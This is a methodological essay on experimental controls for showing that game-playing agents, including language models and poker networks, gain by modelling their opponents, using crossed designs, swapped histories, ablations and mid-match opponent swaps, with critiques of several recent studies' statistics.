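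Bots that never vary make it even harder to show that an agent's gains come from modelling its opponents. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), an early test of a language-model agent, included groups of bots that all played rock, all played paper or all played scissors. Against such a bot, an agent that just plays whatever beats the bot's previous move will win every round after the first, as would an agent with a perfect model of the bot.

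### Bots that differ only in the order of their moves

A second set of three bots can catch the reactive rule. In the long run, all of them play rock, paper and scissors equally often:

- The repeater plays its own previous move again 60% of the time.
- The upgrader plays the move that beats its own previous move 60% of the time.
- The downgrader plays the move that loses to its own previous move 60% of the time.

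Each bot makes each of the other two choices 20% of the time. Habits earn 0 against all three. An agent that always plays the move that beats the bot's previous one earns 0.4 against the repeater, because the repeater is most likely to play the same move again. After playing rock, the upgrader is most likely to play paper. The agent also plays paper, so it earns 0 on average. The downgrader is most likely to follow rock with scissors, which beats paper, so the agent earns −0.4. Its average over the three bots is 0.

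For the crossed design, the experimenter now records each of the agent's moves relative to the bot's previous one: the move that beats it, matches it or loses to it. Once the agents have finished learning, the contrasts are roughly:

| Agent | Rock, paper and scissors bots | Repeater, upgrader and downgrader |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays paper | 0 | 0 |
| Beats the opponent's previous move | 0.24 | 0 |
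| Keeps a tally of the opponent's moves | 0.6 | 0 |
| Keeps a tally of which move follows which | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Assumes the opponent will repeat its last change of move | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The third row shows that an agent with an opponent model can still fail with the second set of bots because the model is too simple. The last row is another reactive rule, which looks back two rounds and expects an opponent that has just gone from rock to paper to play scissors next. It passes both tests, though with small contrasts. For any set of bots, a rule with a long enough memory will pass. A rule that uses the whole match can amount to keeping a tally, so these controls can exclude only rules with short memories.

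Psychologists have tested people against bots of this kind. *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference* (2026) re-analyses experiments by Brockbank and Vul in which each participant played 300 rounds against one of seven bots with stable patterns in how one move followed another. Because each person faced only one bot, differences in play between bots could come partly from differences between the people. The same language model can play every bot, starting each time from an empty history, which avoids that problem.

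### The 43-bot benchmark

Lanctot and colleagues score an agent by its average total against their bots, minus the amount it loses to the bot that does best against it. Greenberg, which won the second of the original competitions, scores 284.5 (an average of 288.2 minus 3.6). Chinchilla 70B scores 155.2 (201.0 minus 45.8), which would place it fourth among the bots.

Scores against individual bots are more useful for detecting opponent modelling. Hennes and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, playing 16 matches of 1,000 rounds against each bot. It averaged 995.0 against the bot that always plays rock (the best possible average is 1,000), 997.5 against one that cycles through rock, paper and scissors (best possible 1,000), and 391.8 against one that plays them in a 20/20/60 ratio (best possible 400).

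Together, these three results exclude many reactive rules. Suppose the agent's paper beat the bot's rock in the last round. The agent should now play paper again against the constant bot but scissors against the cycling bot, so no rule that uses only the last round can do well against both. The two-round rule in the table above can, because one bot always repeats its move and the other always advances one step in the cycle. But that rule would average only about 64 points a match against the 20/20/60 bot.

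However, as in the original study, Gemma only predicted the opponent's next move, and a program played the move that would beat it. The scores are therefore strong evidence that Gemma could predict these bots, but they don't show that it would have acted on its predictions.

Results on a benchmark with a fixed population also don't show whether an agent has learned to model opponents or only how to beat these particular bots. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning against 33 of the bots and tested it on the other ten, repeating this for 50 different splits. Against the bots it had not met, it averaged 120 to 130 points a match, more than half of the 220 averaged by a network that trained and played against the full set.

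Hennes and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a series of complete programs for the game, each of which had to beat the earlier ones. When the model wrote each program in a single attempt, it averaged 130.2 points against the 43 bots if the prompt described the earlier programs and 135.3 if it didn't. The worst loss to any one bot was 66.7 points with descriptions and 614.2 without. An experimenter who looked only at the average would have concluded that information about opponents made no difference.

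### The crossed design in poker

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested responses to seven programs for two-player Texas hold'em. For each program, they typically watched 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each type of situation, and computed an approximate best response to those frequencies. They then played each response against all seven programs and against CFR5, a program close to equilibrium.

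Best responses did very well against their own targets and badly against other programs. The program A60 was so weak that the best response to it won 2.17 small bets per hand, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60.

To reduce such losses, Johanson and colleagues introduced the restricted Nash response. The opponent must follow the modelled strategy with probability *p* and may otherwise play as it likes, and the response is the equilibrium strategy for that modified game. With *p* = 1 this is an ordinary best response, and with *p* = 0 it is ordinary equilibrium play. Averaging over their results gives these winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

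| Strategy | Against its own target | Against the other six programs | Against CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses | 563 | −141 | −214 |
| Restricted Nash responses | 207 | 45 | −26 |
| CFR5 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

The contrast is about 700 for the best responses and 160 for the restricted ones, though both use information about the same targets. Part of the larger figure comes from how badly the best responses do against the wrong opponent. Much of it also comes from A60, without which it falls to about 370. It is therefore useful to report the diagonal relative to an equilibrium baseline as well. By that measure, the best responses gained about 500 and the restricted ones about 140.

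In rock-paper-scissors the effect of caution is easy to calculate. For a player whose model is the rock bot, the restricted Nash response depends on *p* as follows:

- Below 5/9, the opponent can use its free rounds to hide the bias completely, and the response is equilibrium play.
- Between 5/9 and 5/6, the response is paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It earns 0.267 against the rock bot and loses at most 0.333 a round to anyone.
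- Above 5/6, the response is always paper, which earns 0.4 but can lose a full point a round.

With the three mirrored bots, these responses have contrasts of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. An agent can therefore know its opponent's bias exactly and still have a zero contrast because it doesn't trust the pattern to last. A contrast of zero shows that the agent didn't use information about the bias, but not whether it had any.

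### Two trained exploiters

Developers of recent poker agents that learn to adapt during play have tested them with several of these controls. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a neural network to play Leduc hold'em while predicting its opponent's actions. One of the network's inputs is a running record of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises. The test opponents were an equilibrium player and six other types, each at two strengths, such as a "maniac" that raises too much and an "over-caller" that calls too much. The network played three trials of 3,000 hands against each opponent, and an equilibrium strategy played the same deals for comparison.

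The network averaged 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play did against the twelve biased opponents, but earned 0.050 less against the equilibrium player.

The opponents make this a demanding comparison. Caen and colleagues built them by changing an equilibrium player's probabilities only in situations where it already mixes several actions. Their only mistake is playing some actions too often or too rarely, so equilibrium play should just break even against them. Its measured results ranged from −0.047 to +0.041 a hand.

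The average depends heavily on one opponent, though. The network gained 0.821 a hand against the stronger maniac and an average of only 0.041 against the other eleven. Against the weaker over-caller it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they use the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 with only three trial averages per opponent. With the correct multiplier of 4.30, the intervals for five of the eight positive gains still exclude zero.

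These gains do not establish that the network used an opponent model. A fixed strategy that departs from equilibrium to punish frequent raising could also win a lot from maniacs and lose a little to an equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues did not cross the learned responses or hide the opponent's record, but they trained a version with less weight on predicting the opponent. It gained only 0.061 on average and lost 0.283 against the equilibrium player. That suggests the predictions matter, but they scored this version in a single trial of 1,500 hands, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

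Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, provide a more direct test. Their network receives a record of all earlier hands against the current opponent, and they evaluated the same trained network with and without that record. In Leduc hold'em they used eight bots from its training and twelve it had never met, and repeated the whole training process eight times. The average winnings per hand, in big blinds, were:

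| Player | Eight training bots | Twelve new bots |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem with the record | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each bot | 1.53 | 1.92 |

The bots in this test make losing moves (one folds 95% of the time), and equilibrium play wins a good deal from them. A player with no information about the opponent could have earned more than a third of the network's 1.10. The record of earlier hands added 0.56 against the training bots and 0.64 against the new ones. Without that record, the network earned about as much from the new bots as equilibrium play did, so its whole advantage over equilibrium play against them depended on the record.

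Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the network exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. This is true of its winnings in big blinds, but the new bots were easier to exploit. The network captured 45% of the gap between equilibrium play and the best response against the new bots, compared with 62% against the training bots. In Kuhn poker, it averaged 0.38 against the training bots with the record and 0.09 without it, while equilibrium play earned 0.08. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc hold'em, so the gains did not come from reckless play against everyone.

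### How many matches a test needs

Differences between agents can be small. In the pool of two-thirds rock bots and one-third paper bots, knowing the opponent was worth 0.133 a round. Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference of that size between two agents that play 50-round matches. For an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, the number of matches for each agent is

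*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / 0.133²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of an agent's average payoff from one match to the next.

Part of *σ* is luck within the match. When an agent plays paper against the rock bot, the payoff in a single round has a variance of 0.64, so a 50-round average has a variance of 0.64/50 = 0.0128. The rest comes from differences in expected payoff between matches. For example, an agent that finds the rock bot's weakness in two thirds of its matches and plays at random in the others averages 0.267, which is 0.133 less than the average of an agent that always finds it. Its expected payoff is 0.4 in some matches and 0 in others, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19 between matches.

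| Standard deviation of the agents' expected payoffs between matches | Matches needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 47 |

The match has to be the unit of observation because rounds in the same match share a history. An agent that settles on a poor move early may keep playing it, and its 50 rounds then provide much less information than 50 independent ones. If the standard deviation between matches is 0.2 and each agent plays 12 matches, analysing them as 600 independent rounds will make two equally good agents appear significantly different about 32% of the time, instead of 5%.

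Longer matches help very little, because they average out only the luck within each match. Extending every match from 50 rounds to 1,000 reduces the number of matches needed from 47 to 36.

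## Does the gain survive when the agent is given the wrong history, or none?

The previous controls changed the opponent. An experimenter can also keep the opponent fixed and change the record of it that the agent receives. If an agent beats the rock bot by using that bot's record, it should win less when it receives the paper bot's record instead.

The agent can receive:

- the true history of play with this opponent
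- no history
- the true history with the rounds in a different order
- another opponent's history (a transplant)
- a correct description of how the opponent chooses its moves
- the opponent's source code

Changing the history tests whether the agent gets its information about the opponent from that history, whereas giving it a description of the opponent or the opponent's source code tests only whether it can use what it is told.

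### The opponent-specific gain

Let *V*(*j*, *k*) be the agent's average payoff against opponent *j* when it has opponent *k*'s history. The opponent-specific gain is

*V*(*j*, *j*) − *V*(*j*, *k*).

Suppose three agents each read a 50-round record and then play one round against the rock bot. If the two agents that depend on the record play at random without one, the average payoffs are:

| Record supplied | Always plays paper | Beats the opponent's previous move | Keeps a tally of the opponent's moves |
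|---|---|---|---|
| Rock bot's | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Rock bot's, reordered | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Paper bot's | 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.4 |
| Scissors bot's | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The tally-keeper's opponent-specific gain is 0.8 with the paper bot's record and 0.4 with the scissors bot's, an average of 0.6. The reactive rule averages 0.24 and the habit 0. These match the contrasts from the crossed design because both methods compare the same responses. The transplant has the advantage of changing only the record. In a crossed design, the agent might recognise a bot from another cue, such as its name in the prompt.

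Removing the history is simpler than replacing it, but it also shortens the prompt and lets the agent see that it is playing the first round. Suppose an agent plays rock in the first round and paper after that, whoever the opponent is. Against the rock bot, it earns 0 without a history and 0.4 with one, which looks like a benefit from information about the opponent. If it is given the paper bot's history while playing the rock bot, it still plays paper and earns 0.4, so its opponent-specific gain is zero.

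Taking away the history can change other things too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), small open models, most from 2023 and 2024, played 100 rounds with or without a record of their partner's moves. Microsoft's Phi model cooperated in 28% of rounds with the record and 50% without it. But in the condition without a record, the instructions also said that the partner would keep changing, and the partner had no memory. Any of these differences could have caused the increase.

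The wrong history can also mislead the agent. The tally-keeper's payoff is 0.8 higher with the true record than with the paper bot's record, but only 0.4 higher than with no record. It is therefore best to report the payoffs with the true, wrong and missing histories separately.

The agent's own earlier moves need to be the same in every condition. An agent that has exploited the paper bot will have a history of mostly scissors, and a language model might continue that pattern without using the opponent's moves. If the bots ignore the history, the experimenter can keep the agent's moves, replace only the opponent's, and recalculate the scores.

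### Live play overwrites the record

A planted history soon loses its effect if the match continues. Suppose the tally-keeper has read a typical 50-round record of the paper bot, with 10 rocks, 30 papers and 10 scissors, and then plays the rock bot. After *n* live rounds, its tally contains on average 10 + 0.6*n* rocks, 30 + 0.2*n* papers and 10 + 0.2*n* scissors. Scissors looks better than paper as long as

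20 − 0.4*n* > 0.4*n*,

so the agent switches to paper after about 25 rounds. Over 100 rounds it earns about 20 points, compared with 40 if it had started with the true record. The opponent-specific gain has shrunk from 0.8 a round to 0.2, and over 1,000 rounds it would be only 0.02.

The scissors bot's record misleads the agent for longer than the paper bot's does. It makes rock look like the best move, and playing the rock bot doesn't make rock look bad, because that bot plays paper and scissors equally often and rock breaks even against it. Paper starts to look better than rock only after about 100 rounds. Over a 100-round match, the scissors bot's record therefore lowers the agent's score more than the paper bot's record does, although it lowers it less in the first round.

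The planted record affects only the reactive rule's first move. The number of moves a wrong record affects is therefore a clue to how far back the agent looks.

The experimenter can avoid the overwriting by scoring only the first decision after the planted record and repeating the test with many different records. As in the crossed design, the experimenter can calculate the expected payoff of each decision from the bot's known probabilities. Xie and colleagues tested forecasts similarly, using recorded matches that the model's answers could not affect.

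### What reordering can test

Shuffling the rounds doesn't change how often the opponent played each move, so the tally-keeper still earns 0.4 against the rock bot. A gain that survives reordering shows only that the agent didn't need the order of the moves, so the agent may still be modelling its opponent.

Shuffling the history is more useful with opponents like the repeater, the upgrader and the downgrader, which differ only in how one move follows another. An agent that tracks those sequences earns 0.4 a round against them, but about 0 once the experimenter shuffles the history. The experimenter has to shuffle whole rounds, so that each result still matches the two moves that produced it.

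Reversing the record is a stronger test. The upgrader usually goes from rock to paper, so its reversed record usually goes from paper to rock, which is how the downgrader plays. An agent that relies on the reversed record will expect scissors after rock and play rock, which averages −0.4 because the upgrader's most likely move is paper. The agent's opponent-specific gain is 0.8, even though the true and reversed records have the same length, format and number of each move.

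### Describing the opponent

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to forecast an opponent's next move from the history and a statement of the opponent's type and settings. They then tested it on 540 decisions with and without the statement. The mean squared error was 0.012 with the statement and 0.052 without it, or typical errors of about 11 and 23 percentage points. The model had the same history in both conditions, so it had learned to use information about the opponent much better than it could infer that information from the history.

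Some of the difference arose because every training example had included the statement. After further training with the statement left out of half the examples, the error without it was 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the statement always present. The improvement was uneven, and forecasts of the simplest learning opponent got worse. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, also forecasts better when it is told what the opponent believes.

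Giving the agent a correct description of its opponent helps locate a failure. If the agent still plays badly, it has trouble using information about its opponent, whether or not it can infer that information itself.

An improvement from adding the opponent's history can be hard to interpret. In *CEO-Poker*, Li (2026) added a summary of the opponent's past behaviour to the prompt of a poker-playing language model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. Over 1,000 hands against each of seven simple bots, total winnings rose from 1.49 million chips to 4.13 million. But winnings against a bot that always calls fell from 703,000 to 263,000. Two bots, one that always raises and one that always goes all-in, accounted for 83% of the net increase. Calling large bets more readily against every opponent might have had a similar effect. Li calls the experiment a structural comparison rather than a pure ablation, and no condition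 gave the model another opponent's statistics.

### Recovering an opponent's program

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can reconstruct an opponent's program from its play, and whether the reconstruction helps them win. They started with about 15,000 programs that language models had written for tournaments in poker and several games of movement and combat. After removing broken programs and near-duplicates, they kept 40 for each of five games and played them against one another. The best 15 in each game became the hidden targets, 75 in all.

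Each reconstruction took five rounds. In every round, the model saw 20 matches between the target and other programs, and could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing behaviour. It then submitted a program meant to copy the target. Rahmani and colleagues compared the copy's actions with the target's in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. If *D*<sub>0</sub> is the distance for a simple starter program and *D*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest distance reached in any round, the score is

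1 − *D*<sub>min</sub>/*D*<sub>0</sub>.

The twelve models scored between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5). GPT-5.5 reached 83% with a different coding tool and more reasoning. Using the best round somewhat inflates the scores, because the final copy was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of targets, depending on the model.

Two programs may also behave alike because both play the game sensibly. To estimate how alike, Rahmani and colleagues drew five other programs at random and recorded how close the best of them came to the target. That distance averaged 0.35 across the five games, compared with 0.15 to 0.23 for the four models in this comparison. In RoboCode, a tank-battle game, the closest random program was at 0.10. GPT-5's copies were closer to the target, at 0.08, but the other three models' copies were further away, at 0.16 to 0.19.

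Rahmani and colleagues also tried clearing the conversation between rounds, which lowered recovery by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The models still kept their own notes and received new matches in every round, so the small drop doesn't mean that the evidence was unimportant.

### Does the recovered code help?

In the second part of the study, five models wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets, five from each game except poker. Each challenger had five rounds of 30 matches and could revise its program after seeing the results. Blind challengers received only the rules of the game. Challengers in the other conditions also received either the recovered program or the target's true source code in the prompt.

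All five models won most often with the true code, less often with the recovered code and least often when playing blind. An imperfect reconstruction therefore still helped them.

Weaker models benefited more. GPT-5 already played well blind, and its results were similar in all three conditions. For GPT-5 and its smaller version, the true code was a large advantage at first, but it shrank as their blind play improved. For DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, the advantage lasted because their blind play barely improved.

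Rahmani and colleagues also support this conclusion with negative correlations between the blind win rate and the gain from code. The correlations range from −0.41 to −0.81 for the true code and from −0.43 to −0.66 for the recovered code. But each correlation compares different targets for the same model, so it shows that code helps more against difficult targets, not that it helps weaker models more. Part of the negative correlation also comes from how the gain is calculated, as the win rate with code minus the blind win rate. Even if the two win rates were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be −0.71.

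The blind challengers still learned from the results of each round, so the difference between conditions understates the value of information about the opponent, especially in later rounds and for strong models. The first round provides the cleanest comparison.

Rahmani and colleagues used the five targets in each game that the models had recovered best, so the benefit from a typical reconstruction is probably smaller.

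The number of runs is also unclear. The main text gives 540 and the appendix 720, but five models, three conditions, 20 targets and three repetitions should make 900. The reported total of about 81,000 matches fits 540 runs of 150 matches each. Three models would make 540 runs and four would make 720, so these figures may date from earlier stages of the study.

A more serious problem is that no condition supplied another opponent's code. The challengers received a successful competitor's working program and may have used it as a template. In a symmetrical game, a challenger that resubmitted the target's program would win about half its matches. Copying would therefore help any challenger that wins less than half its matches without seeing the code, and it would help the weakest ones most. We would expect the larger benefit for weaker models even if no challenger had analysed the target's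 weaknesses.

The instructions also differed, since the prompt that supplied the code advised challengers to write robust, well-tested programs first, and the blind challengers did not get this advice. In RoboCode, the true code was in Java and the recovered code in Python, so those two conditions differed in language as well as accuracy.

Giving challengers the code of a different, similarly strong target from the same game would address most of these problems. If *k* is that other target, the opponent-specific gain would be the win rate against target *j* with *j*'s code minus the win rate against *j* with *k*'s code. A challenger that copied either program would win about half its matches against *j*, so the subtraction would remove most of the benefit of having a template.

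### Notes from earlier sessions

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, varied the notes that language models carry from one poker session to the next. Their models play Texas hold'em and can rewrite a private notebook after every hand. Three of them played ten sessions of ten hands with notes from an earlier tournament and ten sessions with an empty notebook. Each pair of sessions used the same random seed. The average winnings per session, in chips, were:

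| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 130.0 | 15.4 | 114.6 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.087 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | 45.1 | −109.4 | 0.099 |

The effects have opposite signs, and none is significant at the 5% level. Even if the true effects are as large as those measured, an experimenter would need roughly 22 to 27 pairs of sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting each one.

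The paper is also unclear about which condition had the notes. In the main text it is condition A, and the paper concludes that the notes helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two models. In the captions and the test description it is condition B, which would reverse every effect.

In both conditions, the models still had information about their opponents, because the prompt always included statistics from the current session, such as how often each opponent had entered a pot or raised. The notebook could also contain general lessons about strategy, which might help against any opponent.

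Since the opponents keep the same aliases across sessions, an experimenter could swap the names in the notebook so that each opponent's habits appear under someone else's alias, with the notes on Player 3, for example, listed under Player 5. The notebook's length and general advice would stay the same.

### Removing the opponent-model component

Some agents have a separate component for modelling opponents, and their developers test it by removing it. This also removes the component's computation, so the agent might score lower only because it does less reasoning.

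The agent in *Hypothetical Minds* is an influential example. It used GPT-4 and other models of that period, so its scores are now history. Its opponent-model component asks the language model to propose hypotheses about the opponent's strategy and to predict the opponent's behaviour under each one. After each encounter, it updates the value *V* of every hypothesis it is evaluating:

*V* ← *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*),

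where *r* is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A hypothesis counts as validated once *V* reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise *V* to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A single error then lowers it to 0.23.

A comparison agent called PlanReAct used the same prompts and structure as the full agent but lacked this component. The full agent outscored it in all nine scenarios of a two-player rock-paper-scissors game in which players walk around a map collecting resources. But the component makes eight calls to the language model each time it runs without a validated hypothesis, and the extra calls may help by themselves. In another comparison, an agent that reasoned about the opponent over several calls did better than one that used a single call, although neither checked its hypotheses against the opponent's behaviour.

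Two findings suggest that computation does not explain all of the gain, but neither is conclusive. First, once a hypothesis has been validated, the component needs only two calls instead of eight, yet the agent's rewards rise from around zero or below to consistently high levels. However, validation comes after several encounters, by which time an agent that merely repeats rewarded actions would also have improved. Second, the most expensive episodes, costing more than $10 each, tended to have lower rewards. But a difficult opponent could both delay validation, which raises the cost, and reduce the rewards.

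In *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026) took an agent that models its opponent and added components for reviewing past mistakes and revising its strategy. They used GPT-4o, which is no longer current, and repeated each game five times. The extended agent had the highest average score in 20-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, but against bots that repeat a single move, it did about as well as a version with only the opponent model. Since both versions model the opponent, the extended agent's advantage against the other bots must come from something else, such as the new components or the extra computation. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that makes the same number of calls.

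Liu and colleagues' results for the prisoner's dilemma also show that removing an opponent model can raise the payoff. The language model alone did best against three of the six opponents. Against tit-for-tat, the version with only the opponent model added fell into repeated mutual defection, which they attribute to short-sightedness. A low payoff in such a test can therefore result from how the agent uses its model rather than from a lack of information about the opponent.

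An experimenter can leave the opponent-modelling component in place but give it another opponent's history, which keeps the amount of computation nearly constant. With the agent from *Hypothetical Minds*, the experimenter could insert a hypothesis that the agent had validated against a different bot. The experimenter would have to measure the effect in the first encounter, because the agent can stop relying on the hypothesis after one wrong prediction.

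## What does changing the opponent during a match reveal?

If an agent wins because it has modelled its opponent, secretly replacing that opponent should lower the agent's payoff at first, because the agent still relies on what it learned about the old one. The payoff should then recover as the agent gathers evidence about the new opponent.

A fall in payoff alone is not evidence of modelling. An agent that always plays paper earns 0.4 a round from the rock bot and loses 0.4 a round to the scissors bot. When the scissors bot replaces the rock bot, this agent's payoff falls as far as a modeller's but, unlike a modeller's, never recovers.

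### When the rock bot becomes a scissors bot

Suppose the focal agent plays the rock bot for 50 rounds, and then the scissors bot replaces the rock bot without warning. The best response changes from paper to rock.

When the opponent changes, an agent that tallies moves has counted about 30 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors. The new moves take about 25 rounds to outweigh the old ones, as they do with a planted record from the wrong bot. Until then the agent keeps playing paper and loses 10 points, when it could have won 10 by playing rock.

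An agent that counts only the last ten rounds starts making a profit again about four rounds after the opponent changes. But ten rounds are a noisy sample, and this agent averages only 0.33 a round even against a bot that never changes.

Two measures describe these recoveries, and both need a control match in which the agent faces the scissors bot from the start. The swap loss is the total points by which the agent falls short of its control payoff after the swap. The recovery lag is the number of rounds until its average payoff has made up half of the shortfall.

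| Agent | Average before the swap | Recovery lag (rounds) | Swap cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays paper | 0.4 | No recovery | 0 |
| Beats the opponent's previous move | 0.16 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Counts the last ten rounds | 0.33 | About 4 | About 3 |
| Counts all rounds | 0.4 | About 25 | About 20 |
| Averages each move's past payoffs | 0.4 | About 50 | About 40 |

The habitual player has no swap cost because it does just as badly in the control match. The last agent in the table, a simple reward learner, stops playing paper only after losing the 20 points that paper had won.

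An experimenter can estimate how far back an agent looks by varying when the swap happens. For the agent that counts all rounds, the lag is half the length of the first phase, so it would play badly for 250 rounds after a swap that follows 500 rounds. For the agent with a ten-round memory, the lag stays at about four rounds.

The choice of new opponent also matters. If the rock bot becomes a paper bot, playing paper still breaks even, so the agent that counts all rounds needs about 100 rounds to switch to scissors and gives up 40 points it could have won.

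It is best to look at individual matches as well as the average. The agent that counts all rounds changes its move abruptly, but the change can come anywhere from about 10 to 40 rounds after the swap, depending on chance in the bot's moves. Averaging over many matches makes these sudden changes look like gradual learning.

### Comparison with an ideal observer

No agent can recover immediately from an unannounced swap, because a few scissors in a row may be luck. A fair standard is an ideal Bayesian observer, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose it knows how both bots play and expects one swap, with a 1 in 50 chance in any given round.

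Each time the opponent plays scissors, it triples the odds that the swap has happened. Each rock divides those odds by three, and paper leaves them unchanged. Rock becomes the better choice once the odds pass 1 to 2. That usually takes two or three more scissors than rocks, or about five rounds, and the swap lowers the observer's score by four to five points.

The agent with a ten-round memory recovers slightly faster than this, but only because it abandons good beliefs too easily. Before the swap, it earned about 0.07 points a round less than a best response would have, or 3.5 points over 50 rounds. A short lag therefore indicates skill only if the agent also does well against an unchanging opponent.

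Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, built this kind of quick forgetting into a version of the *Hypothetical Minds* agent that plays rock-paper-scissors. They gave recent predictions more weight because opponents can change strategy, and one wrong prediction is enough to make the agent stop relying on a hypothesis. That suits their bots, which follow their rules 90% of the time. But against the rock bot, the correct hypothesis would fail in two rounds out of five, so the agent would keep discarding it.

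### Announcements, returns and false alarms

Announcing the swap to the agent can separate the time it takes to notice a change from the time it takes to learn about the new opponent. A tally-keeper that is told of the swap can clear its tally and start again. It then averages 0 in the first round, 0.16 in the second and 0.33 by the eleventh, and avoids 25 rounds of losses. An agent that recovers quickly from announced swaps but slowly from unannounced ones has trouble detecting change.

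The announcement itself may affect play, so the experimenter also needs a sham announcement that the opponent has changed when it hasn't. An agent that believes it and discards its model will earn less from the same rock bot for a while. A habitual player will carry on as before, but so may an agent with a model, if it checks the bot's next few moves and finds no change.

Replacing the rock bot with an equilibrium player tests whether the agent stops exploiting a weakness that no longer exists. Every agent's average payoff falls to zero, so the experimenter has to look at the moves. The agent with a ten-round memory soon plays all three moves about equally often. The agent that counts all rounds tends to stay with paper, because the equilibrium player plays all three moves equally often on average and the old surplus of rocks remains in the count, so continued paper play doesn't prove that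 an agent is acting from habit.

Bringing back the first opponent tests whether the agent has kept its model. The test should compare two sequences that both end with the scissors bot and then the rock bot, but one starts with the rock bot and the other with the paper bot. If each of the first two bots plays 50 rounds, an agent with a single tally needs about 50 rounds against the final rock bot to start playing paper in either sequence. An agent that stores a separate model of each opponent should switch faster in the first sequence, because it only has to recognise the rock bot.

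Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a similar experiment with software tools instead of opponents. Language models had three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. Group A was reliable first, then group B. At turn 40, without warning, the reliable group became A again, became the untried group C, or stayed B. The share of calls that went to the reliable group afterwards was:

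| Model | Return to A | Change to C | No change from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.5 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

All four models did better when an earlier group returned than when a new one became reliable. This looks like faster relearning, but MiMo may never have given up its preference for A, since it made only 40% of its calls to group B even while B stayed reliable (last column). In a game, the experimenter should therefore check that the agent has fully adapted to the second opponent before bringing back the first.

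### Language models and strategy switches

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested players in repeated prisoner's dilemma matches where the opponent switched strategy once. The language models, which the paper does not name, took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants.

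These figures are weak evidence of adaptation and even weaker evidence of opponent modelling. The same table gives recovery times of 2.1 rounds for the models and 3.2 for people against opponents that never switched, so the switch may not cause most of the measured lag. The paper's abstract says that the models rival or surpass people at adapting, as the table suggests, but its introduction says that they are worse.

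The payoffs are inconsistent too. The models reportedly cooperated in 66.8% of rounds after the switch. With the usual 3 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, they could average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 points a round. The table gives 4.01, which is impossible if it is an average over the same rounds.

Singh and colleagues plot recovery as how far cooperation returns to its earlier level. But if a cooperative opponent has become an unconditional defector, the best response is to defect from then on, so a return to cooperation is a mistake. A quick response also doesn't require a model of the opponent, because tit-for-tat reacts to any change after one round.

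*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative test. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt against scripted opponents. In the stag hunt, joint cooperation gives the highest payoff, but cooperating alone gives less than a safe option. Each opponent had fixed probabilities of choosing to cooperate and of carrying out its choice successfully. In one version, the agent rated the opponent after each round on traits such as trustworthiness and reliability, and kept the ratings in its prompt.

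In the stag hunt, against opponents that did not change, the ratings raised the agent's score for choosing the best move from 0.20 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. When the opponent's traits reversed at round 25, the agent with ratings did worse than the agent without them. The agent with ratings often kept proposing to cooperate for several rounds after the opponent had stopped cooperating, and cited the earlier evidence. One would expect this result if the earlier gain had depended on information about the old opponent.

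In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the agent with ratings still did better than the other after the change, although it adapted more slowly than it had learned about unchanging opponents. It was also instructed to focus on dominant patterns rather than isolated events, which would delay its response to any change. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest giving recent evidence more weight.

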